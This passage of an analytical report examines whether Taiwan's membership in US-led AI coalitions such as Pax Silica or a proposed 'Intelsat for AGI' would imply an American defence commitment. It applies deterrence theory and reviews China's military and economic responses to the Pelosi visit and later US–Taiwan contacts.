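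These projects matter more to Taiwan than the Declaration's wording, because an industrial zone or security hub with American investment would give the United States something to lose on the island. None of the announced projects is in Taiwan. If Taiwan signed, it could expect to compete for later ones, and the effect on its defence would depend on what partners chose to build there.

### The San Francisco Declaration

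Helberg convened a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco in November 2026, and on 15 November ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the seven original signatories of Pax Silica, plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. More than half of the coalition's signatories did not sign the new declaration at first, and signing the Pax Silica declaration does not make a government party to it.

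The new declaration is closer to security policy than the old one. Its signatories agree that economic security is fundamental to national security and define two kinds of asset that need protection (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026).

The first is sensitive technology: goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need and that could give a hostile party military or intelligence advantages or undue economic leverage if it stole or acquired them. The second is critical infrastructure: ports, terminals, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories are concerned about disruption and hostile control of these systems, and about exposure of the data that passes through them.

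They also proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in major industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply-chain security
- security and resilience of the technology

Helberg told the Financial Times that chip designs, the machines that make chips and the ports they ship from may all be in different countries. In his view, the declaration mattered because the participants had agreed to share responsibility for securing all of these. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported his remarks in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026).

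The text sounds similar. The signatories affirm that each of them is safer when the whole group is watchful, and that they act as aligned partners "in defence of the prosperity and independence of our peoples". A reader who saw those phrases out of context might think they came from an alliance treaty.

The actions attached to them are much more modest. Each government is to strengthen enforcement of its own rules on sensitive technology and infrastructure, and to coordinate with the others. 观察者网 notes that the signatories have not drawn up a common list of controlled technologies or created legally binding export restrictions. Bureaucracy Times adds that the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments and who will pay. In the 1954 defence treaty, the United States declared that it would act if an armed attack took place, whereas here it has agreed to be vigilant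 alongside others, and "security" mostly means stopping theft, sabotage and dependence on a single supplier.

The definitions would nevertheless fit Taiwan closely. Its chip plants are manufacturing capabilities of the kind the signatories want to protect, and a Chinese blockade would disrupt its ports and energy supplies. If Taiwan signed, the United States and at least nine other governments would have described protecting such assets as a "shared endeavour" with Taiwan among the partners. That would not oblige anyone to break a blockade, but Taipei, and anyone in Washington who favoured intervention, could quote the text. The reference to the "independence of our peoples" would also cause trouble, since Beijing would be unlikely to overlook that word in a document Taiwan had signed.

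European governments have already shown that the wording is negotiable. Some EU members thought the definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure were too broad and would give Washington too much discretion. The Trump administration also wanted the term "super intelligence", while the European Commission wanted to clarify that the EU understood this to mean artificial intelligence. The final text includes a footnote to that effect for some participants. A similar footnote on names and status might help Taiwan sign, though a dispute over sovereignty is much harder to settle than one over a technical term.

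Taiwan did not sign in San Francisco. Accounts of the retreat name the ten signatories but do not mention a Taiwanese delegation, so Taiwan probably did not take a prominent part, though it could have attended quietly. Two days later the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, in *川習會前夕設「AI抗中防線」 美國拉盟友簽署9國宣言* (2026), still described Taiwan as a participant that had not signed. Washington expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission, but not Taiwan, to add their signatures that week.

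The timing alone does not establish that Washington kept Taiwan away to please Beijing. Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after the ceremony, and inviting Taiwan to sign a security declaration that week would have been a pointed gesture. But the retreat was for founders, and Taiwan had not signed the first declaration, so it was unlikely to be invited whatever the date.

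### The design of an "Intelsat for AGI"

A joint body that built AI would give its members far more than a declaration does. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposed one in January 2026 under the working name "Intelsat for AGI". He wants a group of mostly democratic governments to have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time. With no rival close behind, they could slow down at dangerous moments. Sharing control among several governments would also make it harder for any one country, including the United States, to use AGI to dominate the rest.

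Nine countries, in two groups, would be the founders. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes, which already share secret intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to making advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power over anyone who wants to build AI. MacAskill concedes the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks starting with a small group may be the only feasible option.

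The shared kill switches and divided model weights guard against an attempt by Washington, the strongest member, to seize the data centres after AGI arrives. Decrypting the weights would require two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree.

The voting rules have a similar purpose. With its 52 per cent of the votes, Washington could block a major decision alone but would need other members' support to pass one. The nine founders together would hold 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds that such decisions require, so if they all agreed, they would not need the votes of anyone who joined later.

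Members would contribute money, goods or services and give up some freedom to develop AI on their own. Under the draft treaty attached to the proposal, a member would need the project's approval and oversight to train a model using more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In return, members would receive a share of profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy the most advanced chips.

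### Taiwan's place in the proposal

Taiwan would qualify as a founder ahead of most of the countries on the list if judged by its importance to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join as a member. He does not propose China as a founder either, because he presumes that the United States would refuse. Both could join later. The draft treaty invites other "economic areas" to become members and names China, the EU and "Chinese Taipei" as examples. Taiwan already takes part in APEC under that name, alongside China.

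Taiwan is not on the list of founding members, but the rules for admission would favour it. Keeping out a willing applicant counts as a major decision, which takes two-thirds of the votes, so admission appears to be the default for anyone who will invest and follow the rules. The United States could block a vote to exclude Taiwan with its own 52 per cent. China could not keep Taiwan out even if it joined first and bought every share open to later members, because those shares come to only 23 per cent. China could still threaten to leave, or refuse to join while Taiwan was a member.

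If Taiwan joined later, its government would have votes in proportion to its shares. The proposal also gives every country that holds more than 1 per cent of the investment a seat on a board of governors. MacAskill uses "country" for the board and "economic area" for membership, and he does not explain whether Chinese Taipei would count as a country. A seat beside ministers or ambassadors from the founding states would raise Taiwan's standing more than a shareholding would, so someone would have to settle whether it qualifies before it joined.

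The draft treaty does not include a promise of mutual defence. Its nearest equivalent is a rule that countries outside the project would keep their "good standing" only if they had not carried out cyber attacks or other aggressive action against members. Countries in good standing would receive a fraction of the profits, access to some of the project's models and the right to trade in AI products. Those that lost it would be cut off from AI-related trade. If Taiwan were a member and China were not, a Chinese attack on Taiwan would be grounds for cutting China off, though the members would have to vote for this as a major decision.

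The project would therefore respond to an attack on a member with economic exclusion. If AGI were as valuable as MacAskill expects, exclusion could hurt more than most sanctions, and Beijing might take the threat seriously. But the United States could impose the full penalty without sending forces, which would leave strategic ambiguity formally intact. The draft also offers members and countries in good standing a commitment that others will not use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. This is a promise not to attack and does not oblige anyone to come to another country's aid. Even this promise would be awkward to apply to Taiwan, since most governments do not recognise it as a country and Beijing considers the island to be under its own sovereignty.

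The project would depend on Taiwan's factories whatever Taiwan's status in it. MacAskill expects the project to persuade TSMC to increase production and to get early access to the newest chips. He also suggests stricter defence requirements for important suppliers, for example on cyber-defence. The project would therefore increase American interest in protecting TSMC, and much of that increase would happen even if Taiwan never joined.

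Founding membership would also differ from later membership because of the countries Taiwan would be joining. The United States has working defence treaties with seven of the eight other proposed founders. It suspended its treaty obligations to the eighth, New Zealand, in 1986, but the two remain close intelligence partners. As a tenth founder, Taiwan would be the only one whose sole past or present place among US treaty allies and close intelligence partners came through a treaty that Washington ended. Beijing would have more reason to see an American security commitment in a seat among those nine countries than in a signature on Pax Silica beside India, Singapore and Qatar.

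## How could joining an AI project come to count as a promise to fight?

A government can become committed to a war it never promised to fight if staying out would harm it more than fighting. Scholars developed this theory mostly by studying troops, treaties and public threats, so anyone who applies it to an AI project must judge how closely a signature or a data centre resembles those things.

### Commitments without treaties

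The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In its second chapter, "The Art of Commitment", he observed that nobody doubted the United States would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt it would defend France. Washington had to make threats about distant places as believable as threats about home.

Schelling thought that American commitments depended on one another. If Washington gave way in Berlin, Moscow would stop believing its commitments elsewhere, so the United States had to defend Berlin whatever the city itself was worth. He called this the interdependence of commitments, and it can bind a country that has signed nothing. When China attacked India in 1962, the United States had at most a slight formal commitment to help, but Schelling suspected that it was almost as committed as a treaty would have made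 it, because it could not let China learn that seizing large territories was safe. The obligation was not really to the Indians, although they would have benefited from it.

A protégé, a weaker state that a stronger one supports, can also create part of its protector's commitment through its own actions. After 1949 the Republic of China still held Quemoy, a small island close to the mainland. US leaders had little wish to fight for the island, but by 1958 they felt they could not be seen to abandon it under pressure from the mainland. Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, had moved many of his best troops there, where they could not easily escape an attack. He had to defend the island or suffer a military disaster, and that left the United States to rescue him.

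Governments sometimes commit themselves on purpose. In 1955 Congress passed the Formosa Resolution, which authorised the president to use force to protect Taiwan, then often called Formosa. Schelling read the resolution and the defence treaty of the same period as a public ceremony aimed mainly at Beijing and Moscow. He argued that the ceremony increased the obligation it announced, because the United States could not back down afterwards without an intolerable loss of prestige. But he warned that such resolutions would carry less weight if Congress passed them for every small territory. In his view, real political involvement took more than "a casual vote or a signature on a piece of paper".

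Signing the Pax Silica Declaration looks much more like the casual signature than the ritual of 1955. Schelling's argument about interdependence also suggests that much of any American commitment to Taiwan already exists, because Japan and South Korea would draw conclusions if the United States abandoned Taiwan, whether or not Taiwan belonged to an AI coalition. Membership could only add to that commitment.

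Beijing would partly determine how much joining the project added to any US commitment to Taiwan. In Schelling's account, the United States becomes identified with a place when its adversary expects it to fight there and Washington knows this. Neither government fully controls those expectations. If Chinese leaders treated a supply-chain agreement as an alliance, and American leaders knew that they did, abandoning Taiwan would do Washington more harm than the text of the agreement implied.

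### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. Leaders can *tie their hands* by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as punishment by voters. Political scientists call these penalties *audience costs*. Leaders can also *sink costs* by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, which they pay for whether or not they later fight.

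A public promise can change a president's decision about whether to fight in a way that money already spent cannot. Suppose a president thinks fighting for Taiwan would leave the United States 10 units worse off than standing aside. If he has publicly promised to fight, and breaking the promise would bring a loss of 15 units, standing aside becomes 5 units worse than fighting, so he fights. If he has instead spent 15 units on a base, that money is gone whatever he does, so fighting is still 10 units worse and he stays out.

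Let *w* be the value of fighting compared with standing aside, *a* the audience cost and *m* the sunk cost. The president fights if *w* − *m* > −*a* − *m*. The *m* cancels, which leaves *w* > −*a*.

Spending the money can still persuade Beijing, because a government that cared little about Taiwan would not have spent it. Sinking costs therefore mainly reveals an existing interest, while tying hands gives the president a new reason to fight. Taiwan's membership in an AI project could change what Beijing and Taipei believe through either mechanism, but it would change what the United States is likely to do only if it tied the president's hands or altered *w* itself.

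Some acts do more than one of these things. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilising an army costs money whether or not there is a war, and also makes fighting more attractive by improving the chance of winning. A jointly owned asset in Taiwan might raise *w* in a different way, by giving the United States more to save.

Fearon thought leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that in practice leaders avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into "the wrong war". He finds that every alliance since 1945 contains flexible language that lets its members stay out of a war without violating the treaty. American decision-makers mostly did not believe their alliances bound them tightly. He treats Lyndon Johnson, who believed in 1964 that an alliance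 required him to defend South Vietnam, as an exception.

If governments leave themselves ways to avoid fighting even in defence treaties, they are unlikely to bind themselves to fight in an agreement about chips. But Reiter's argument is mainly about what governments write and intend. Beijing could still read a stronger commitment into an agreement than the governments that signed it intended.

Experiments suggest that public promises constrain a president, but only loosely. Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, surveyed 2,226 people online in the summer of 2014. Everyone read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. When the president had said he would stay out and did so, 51 per cent approved. When he had threatened to send forces and then did not, only 29 per cent approved, so breaking the threat lowered his approval by 22 points.

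The penalty vanished when the president had an excuse. Some respondents also read that he had received new information suggesting that involvement was not in American interests, and that military experts agreed. Approval among them was 65 per cent, higher than if he had never made the threat. A president who wanted to avoid a war with China could easily find experts to warn him against it. But the experiment used an unnamed country, and abandoning a democracy that Americans had heard about for decades might be harder to explain.

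### Do tripwires work?

A *tripwire* is a person or asset placed where an attack would hit it, which makes the country that placed it more likely to be drawn into the fight. Schelling's example was the American garrison in West Berlin. Its 7,000 soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but he wrote that they could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". An AI project that put American staff or equipment in Taiwan might have a similar effect, even if no one called it a military deployment.

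*The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), by the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, disputes that small forces have this power. The deaths of a few soldiers may not make the public want a war. An attacker may also expect to win before reinforcements arrive, leaving the defender with a *fait accompli* that would be very hard to reverse.

As evidence on public reactions, they note that attacks on two American destroyers in the Atlantic had killed 126 Americans by October 1941, but there was no public outrage and President Franklin Roosevelt did not retaliate. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew its forces from both places. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have had nothing to deter.

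Reiter and Poast's main test is Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, and he put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950, with only a few hundred left, Stalin approved an invasion on the understanding that it would be over in days. Only the larger force seems to have deterred him.

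The Korean case has mixed implications for Taiwan. The small American presence failed to prevent the war, but the United States did fight. Deterring an attack and drawing in the defender are separate effects, and Reiter and Poast are mainly interested in deterrence. It is also hard to credit the few hundred Americans with drawing their country into the war. Schelling thought nobody could have confidently guessed in May 1950 what the United States would do, and he attributed its later decision to circumstances and the president's judgement.

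Slack disagrees in a doctoral dissertation on tripwires in conventional war, arguing that scholars underestimate the political power of a small force, which can tie leaders' hands even though it costs relatively little to send. The dispute is over whether leaders and voters would feel obliged to fight once people had died, and survey experiments can test this for voters.

Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave described one such experiment in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea ...* (2018). They showed 1,200 online participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and randomly varied 15 characteristics of the conflict. The table below gives each condition's approximate effect on support for American intervention.

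| Condition | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the country | No US troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No US troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty | No treaty | +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties | Several hundred | −8 |
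| More than 10,000 US casualties | Several hundred | −17 |

Ward and Musgrave's respondents cared far more about whether the United States would win and how many Americans would die than about any earlier tie to the victim. If a defence treaty moves opinion by only 5 points, a declaration on AI supply chains probably moves it by less. Nobody had yet attacked the American troops in these scenarios, so the experiment could not measure anger at their deaths.

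Their follow-up, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), did describe attacks on American forces, but in two experiments the attacks raised support for escalation only modestly. The increase seemed to come more from a desire for revenge than from concern for the country's reputation. This matters for an AI project because people want revenge much more when compatriots are killed than when computers are destroyed.

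### Which signals carry most weight

*Identifying the level of major power support signaled for protégés* (2019), by Roseanne McManus and Mark Nieman, combines alliances, arms transfers, joint exercises and other signals into a single score for how much support each major power signaled for each minor power from 1950 to 2012. The weight of each signal varies by major power, but alliances and military exercises are generally among the most informative. Taiwan's alliance with the US ended in 1980, and an AI agreement would not replace it. But if an AI project led to joint exercises in defending its facilities, those would be a much stronger signal than the agreement.

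A signal's visibility matters as well as its cost. In *The Logic of "Offstage" Signaling*, McManus and Yarhi-Milo (2017) separate highly visible "frontstage" signals from "offstage" ones, which are less visible but still costly. They explain the choice between them partly by domestic politics. A signing ceremony for Taiwan would be a frontstage signal that costs almost nothing. Quiet work on the cyber-defence of Taiwan's chip plants would be offstage and cost more, and Beijing would learn more about American priorities from that work if it found out.

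Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, uses Taiwan, China and the United States as an example of signalling among three governments. He observes that policymakers in Taipei are very sensitive to the level of American commitment. American officials usually affirm both some commitment to defend the island and support for the one-China policy. An invitation to an AI project would upset that balance if officials presented it as support for Taiwan without also affirming the one-China policy.

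### An "ally" without a defence pledge

US law already treats Taiwan as a *major non-NATO ally*, a status that sounds like an alliance. Countries with this status get favourable treatment in military trade and cooperation. They can receive surplus American equipment on preferential terms, host American reserve stockpiles and take part in joint defence research. The State Department says the status carries no security commitment.

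Section 1206 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for fiscal year 2003 requires the US government to treat Taiwan, for the purpose of arms transfers, as though it were a major non-NATO ally. Because of the words "as though", the US did not have to formally designate a government it does not recognise. President George W. Bush signed the act in September 2002 but objected that people could misread the section as a change in the one-China policy, which he said remained the same.

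Strategic ambiguity has coexisted with this status for 24 years, which is good evidence that Washington can give Taiwan a partner's privileges, and even use the word "ally", without committing to defend it. The precedent has limits, because the provision is a technical rule in a long American statute. Taiwan did not sign it alongside other governments, and no president held a ceremony for it.

Other countries' experience supports the narrow reading. President Barack Obama made Afghanistan a major non-NATO ally in 2012, but American forces left in 2021 as the Taliban took over. Qatar had the same status when Israel bombed a Hamas delegation in Doha in September 2025, and the United States did not respond with force. Later that month, President Trump issued an executive order saying the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own peace and security, and would respond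 with military measures if necessary. He would have had little need for the order if major non-NATO ally status already included that promise.

### The Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine received something closer to a promise. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. In December 1994, Ukraine, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a memorandum in Budapest as Ukraine gave up its claim to these weapons and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

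The other three governments agreed to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also agreed to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered or was threatened with aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. None of them promised to fight for Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because Washington used "guarantees" for its commitments to NATO allies. The distinction was weaker in Ukrainian, where the word used in the memorandum's title also means "guarantees".

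When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for consultations, but Russia refused to take part. The United States and the United Kingdom imposed sanctions. Many Ukrainians felt the West had broken its word. American officials could reply that it had never promised military intervention. President Volodymyr Zelensky invoked the memorandum again in February 2022, days before Russia's full invasion. The United States then sent Ukraine large quantities of arms, but President Biden ruled out sending troops to fight.

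The careful wording therefore left the United States free to stay out of the war, but it did not prevent accusations of betrayal. It is hard to say how much the memorandum contributed to American aid, because Washington had other strong reasons to oppose Russia. An AI declaration would promise Taiwan far less than the memorandum promised Ukraine, which at least concerned borders and force. But Washington has deliberately left unclear whether it would fight for Taiwan, which it never did for Ukraine, so a vague text could add to a stronger existing expectation that it would fight.

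Ukraine felt betrayed partly because of what it had given up. Taiwan could feel the same way if it moved chip production to the United States, or accepted limits on its own AI development, in return for membership. Those concessions would strengthen its moral claim on Washington, but the more production it moved, the less the United States would lose if China took the island.

### Testing the features of membership

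"Membership" can include anything from a signature to a share in a data centre. The table below applies Fearon's distinction to each feature of membership from the American side. Its judgements are inferences, because the studies cited above concern threats, treaties and troops rather than AI projects.

| Feature | Does it sink costs? | Does it tie hands? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | Only through Beijing's retaliation | Very little |
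| "Shared responsibility" language | No | A little, if leaders keep repeating it |
| A vote in a joint body | No | Hardly at all |
| US staff in Taiwan | A little | Weakly, if they stay during a crisis |
| Computing centres in Taiwan | Yes, heavily | Only as far as fighting would save them |
| Custody of part of a model's weights | A little | Hardly at all |
| Presidential rhetoric | No | Yes, but loosely |

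The United States gives up almost nothing by letting Taiwan sign a declaration. But if Beijing retaliated, the United States would suffer immediate harm, and Taipei could learn something about how much Washington valued the island from its willingness to accept that harm. Chinese retaliation could therefore make the signature a more convincing signal of US support.

**"Shared responsibility" language.** An audience can punish a leader for breaking his word only if it can tell that he has broken it. Levy and colleagues suggest that audiences can more easily enforce a threat with a clear trigger. The San Francisco Declaration does not specify what any signatory would do about a blockade. Schelling expected governments with vague commitments to choose the lenient reading. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall, the West interpreted its vague obligations to the whole city as not requiring force.

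**A vote.** Under Forethought's plan, the United States would keep its majority whether or not Taiwan held shares, and the project could continue without Taiwan's vote. Years of meetings might strengthen the identification that Schelling described, but only slowly. If China conquered the island and claimed its shares, the other members would face an awkward question about who could vote them. They could settle that in advance with a rule on who may vote, which would be much easier than fighting a war.

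**US staff in Taiwan.** American officials and other citizens already live on the island, so project staff would add to an existing presence. Reiter and Poast mention a small group of marines the United States sent in 2018, officially to protect diplomatic personnel. Some observers thought the marines could serve only as a tripwire in an invasion. Engineers would be an even weaker tripwire, because Washington could evacuate them when a crisis began. Telling them to stay would reveal more about its intentions than posting them there had. The survey results on revenge suggest that an attack that killed them would somewhat increase support for war.

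**Computing centres** would be the most expensive feature and the one whose importance is easiest to overstate. A $20 billion centre in Taiwan would cost 1 per cent of the $2 trillion that, on the Brookings–RAND estimate, the United States would lose if it lost Taiwan's technology industry. A president unwilling to fight to prevent that loss would not fight to protect the centre.

The centre would strengthen the case for fighting only if US intervention made it more likely to survive. If *V* is the centre's value, *p* its chance of surviving if the United States intervenes and *q* its chance if the United States does not, the centre adds *V*(*p* − *q*) to the value of fighting. A large, immobile building that depends on the local power grid might not survive a war in either case, and US intervention could make the fighting around it heavier. If the United States mainly feared that China would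 capture the machines, it could disable or destroy them without defending Taiwan. Forethought's kill switches would make that easier.

However, *V* could be far more than the cost of the building if the centre ran models that the project could not replace elsewhere. Sensible planners would avoid this by not depending on a single site within range of Chinese missiles.

**Custody of part of a model's weights.** The design that stops any one government from taking the model also lets the founders lose any one part and still use it. If Taiwan became a tenth founder under the two-thirds rule, decrypting the model would take seven of the ten parts. If China captured Taiwan's part, it would hold only that one, and the other founders would still have nine. The United States would want to change its security arrangements quickly, but it would not need to retake the island to keep using the model.

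A president's public statements require no sacrifice when he makes them, but they come closest to tying his hands because voters and allies can remember them. Such statements are separate from membership in an AI project, but the two could reinforce each other. If Taiwan had joined, a president could repeat Biden's claim that the US has a commitment to defend it and cite a document with both governments' names on it. If he announced at the signing that America defends its AI partners, Beijing would have good reason to give the speech more weight than the text. His successor could still drop the promise, as Trump's conduct in 2026 showed.

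### Would anyone believe a disclaimer?

Washington could try to prevent this by stating in the agreement that it creates no defence obligation and does not change any government's policy on Taiwan. This would remove any remaining legal doubt, but convincing Beijing would be harder.

Schelling thought that commitments "can even exist when we deny them". He reasoned that if a government could cancel a commitment with a declaration, it would have been worthless in the first place. The experiment by Levy and colleagues also tested presidents who promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. Breaking that promise lowered their approval by 12 points. When the president cited new information, the drop was only 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A president who had disclaimed any duty to defend Taiwan could therefore cite new information and change his mind without losing much support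 at home, so Chinese planners could not safely assume that he would stay out.

They can also learn from history. In January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that the United States would not get involved in China's civil conflict or give military aid to Chinese forces on Taiwan. Within six months he had sent the US Navy's Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. A week after Truman's announcement, his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, gave a speech describing an American defence perimeter that left out both Taiwan and South Korea. Reiter and Poast cite internal discussions in which Soviet and Chinese officials dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen", though many people later blamed it for encouraging the North Korean invasion.

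A disclaimer can still be useful to people who are not trying to predict a war. Schelling believed that the Berlin Wall would have embarrassed Washington less if American diplomats had prepared public opinion for it, because people would have expected less. Similarly, a clear statement when Taiwan joined that membership was not a promise to defend it would make it harder for Taipei or members of Congress to argue later that the United States had broken its word, which would lower what Fearon calls the audience cost of staying out.

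A statement that the United States has no commitment to defend Taiwan would apply far beyond AI and could suggest that it would stay out of a war. A narrower statement, that the agreement does not change existing policy, would be easier for Beijing to believe. Chinese leaders could still suspect that America would fight and yet accept that a declaration on supply chains had not made this more likely. They would have less reason to accept it if the agreement also put American staff and equipment in Taiwan and the two governments began holding exercises to protect them.

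## What did China do after Nancy Pelosi's visit and other high-level contacts?

China has often answered official contact between the United States and Taiwan with military exercises around the island. The best-documented case followed a visit to Taipei in August 2022 by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. The exercises lasted about a week. China also broke off talks with the United States, most of which resumed within two years. But Chinese military aircraft, which had seldom crossed the middle of the Taiwan Strait before the visit, have crossed it routinely since.

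Such cases are the closest guide to how Beijing might react if Taiwan joined an AI project. They are weaker evidence about whether Beijing would see membership as an American promise to defend Taiwan, because China can hold a military exercise to punish a rise in Taiwan's standing without believing that the US has made such a promise.

### The exercises of August 2022

Pelosi had planned to visit Taiwan in the spring but caught COVID-19. After the Financial Times reported her new plan on 19 July, President Biden said US military officials thought the trip was "not a good idea", but he did not publicly ask her to stay away. She landed on the evening of 2 August, met President Tsai Ing-wen the next day and then left.

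China's military activity began before Pelosi arrived, according to CSIS's *Tracking the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis*, a day-by-day record from a Washington think tank. China flew drones over one of Taiwan's outlying islands on 28 July, and by 1 August it had put the command responsible for Taiwan on high alert. Soon after Pelosi landed, Chinese state media announced exercises from 4 to 7 August in six zones around the island. Reports emerged the next day of a seventh zone, to the east, which stayed in force until 8 August.

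The zones surrounded Taiwan. One was about 50 kilometres from Taipei and close to two ports, and another lay off Kaohsiung, the busiest port. Three overlapped Taiwan's territorial waters, although Chinese warships had not entered the main island's territorial waters by 8 August.

On 4 August the PLA fired ballistic missiles into the zones. Taiwan and China both counted 11, which landed north, east and south of the island. Japan counted nine. Its defence minister said five landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone off Hateruma, a small southern island, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China conducts ‘precision missile strikes’ near Taiwan after Pelosi visit* (2022). Japan has rights to fish and minerals in that zone, but the waters are not its territory. Japan also estimated that at least four missiles flew over Taiwan, which no Chinese missile had done before. Taiwan's government played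 down the danger, saying the missiles passed more than 100 kilometres up, far above its airspace.

Chinese aircraft crossed the *median line*, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Strait. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *Four Years Later* (2026), an American general drew the line in 1955, and both sides tacitly stayed behind it for decades. On 3 August, 22 aircraft crossed it, as many as during an entire two-day exercise in September 2020, and on 5 August, 49 crossed it.

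Taiwan also counts aircraft that enter its air defence identification zone (ADIZ), where it expects approaching aircraft to identify themselves. The zone extends far beyond Taiwan's sovereign airspace, so an aircraft can enter it without violating Taiwanese territory. According to CSIS, an average of about three Chinese military aircraft a day entered the zone between January and the start of August 2022, rising to nearly 26 a day from 2 to 8 August.

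The PLA extended the exercises and declared them over on 10 August, but the crossings continued. The first day without one was 27 August, more than three weeks after Pelosi left.

### Trade bans, sanctions and cancelled talks

Beijing also imposed economic penalties. Just before the visit, it stopped imports from more than 100 Taiwanese food companies. On 3 August it banned Taiwanese citrus fruit and two kinds of fish, and stopped exporting natural sand, a building material, to the island. It officially attributed the food bans to pests, pesticide residues and traces of coronavirus on packaging. China did not restrict semiconductors, since its own manufacturers needed Taiwanese chips.

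China then announced sanctions on Pelosi and her immediate family. Later in August it sanctioned seven Taiwanese politicians and officials, including Hsiao Bi-khim, then Taiwan's representative in Washington. She is now vice president and has asked for Taiwan to take part in Pax Silica.

On 5 August, China's foreign ministry cancelled three channels of military contact with the United States: talks between senior commanders, annual talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal migrants.

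Most of these measures were temporary. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2022, and China began buying the two kinds of fish again in March 2023. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts, and the defence policy talks took place in January 2024.

Chinese military flights across the median line of the Taiwan Strait did not return to their earlier pattern, and crossings that once made front pages are now routine. The Global Taiwan Institute counts 302 aircraft across the line in August 2022 and 263 in the rest of that year. The annual total was 703 in 2023 (about 59 a month), 1,472 in 2024 and about 1,500 in 2025 (about 125 a month). No other month has matched August 2022.

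FPRI's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) records 972 flights into the wider ADIZ in 2021, 1,738 in 2022 and 1,703 in 2023. The total hardly changed in the year after the visit, while crossings of the median line rose by a quarter. The PLA was flying closer to Taiwan but not more often, which gives Taiwanese commanders less time to judge whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack. A fighter can reach the main island from the line in about ten minutes.

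### Other responses, 1995 to 2026

The table lists the main cases. Each delay is the time from the trigger to the start of the military response, though in some cases which event was the trigger is disputed.

| Trigger | Date | Chinese military response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Lee Teng-hui visits the United States | June 1995 | Missile tests from 21 July, then further drills and tests until March 1996 | About six weeks |
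| US health secretary Alex Azar visits Taiwan | August 2020 | Fighters briefly cross the median line | During the visit |
| US under secretary of state Keith Krach visits Taiwan | September 2020 | Two-day exercise; 22 aircraft cross the line | During the visit |
| Pelosi visits Taiwan | 2–3 August 2022 | Seven zones, 11 missiles, mass crossings | Announced the same night; missiles two days later |
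| Tsai Ing-wen meets House Speaker Kevin McCarthy in California | 5 April 2023 | Joint Sword, 8–10 April | Three days |
| Vice President Lai Ching-te passes through New York and San Francisco | August 2023 | Air and sea drills on 19 August | One day after his return |
| Lai's inaugural speech as president | 20 May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A, 23–24 May | Three days |
| Lai's National Day speech | 10 October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B, 14 October | Four days |
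| Lai calls China a "foreign hostile force" | 13 March 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A, 1–2 April | 19 days |
| Disputed: Japanese remarks, Pax Silica summit or US arms package | November–December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025, 29–30 December | 12 to 52 days |
| None announced | November 2026 | Unnamed naval drills with more than 100 vessels | Unknown |

Lee's 1995 visit was officially a private trip to give a speech at Cornell University, where he had studied. The US secretary of state had told his Chinese counterpart that a visa would be inconsistent with unofficial relations with Taiwan, but President Bill Clinton granted one after both houses of Congress voted overwhelmingly in favour. The last missile tests, in March 1996, came shortly before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, and Beijing probably meant them to influence voters more than to respond to a visit nine months earlier.

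Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan. The United States did not become more cautious in its promises in 2022 either. Within six weeks of the end of the August exercises, Biden said for the fourth time that American forces would defend the island. If China responded to Taiwan's admission to an AI project by firing missiles, that response might strengthen the American commitment more than the admission itself.

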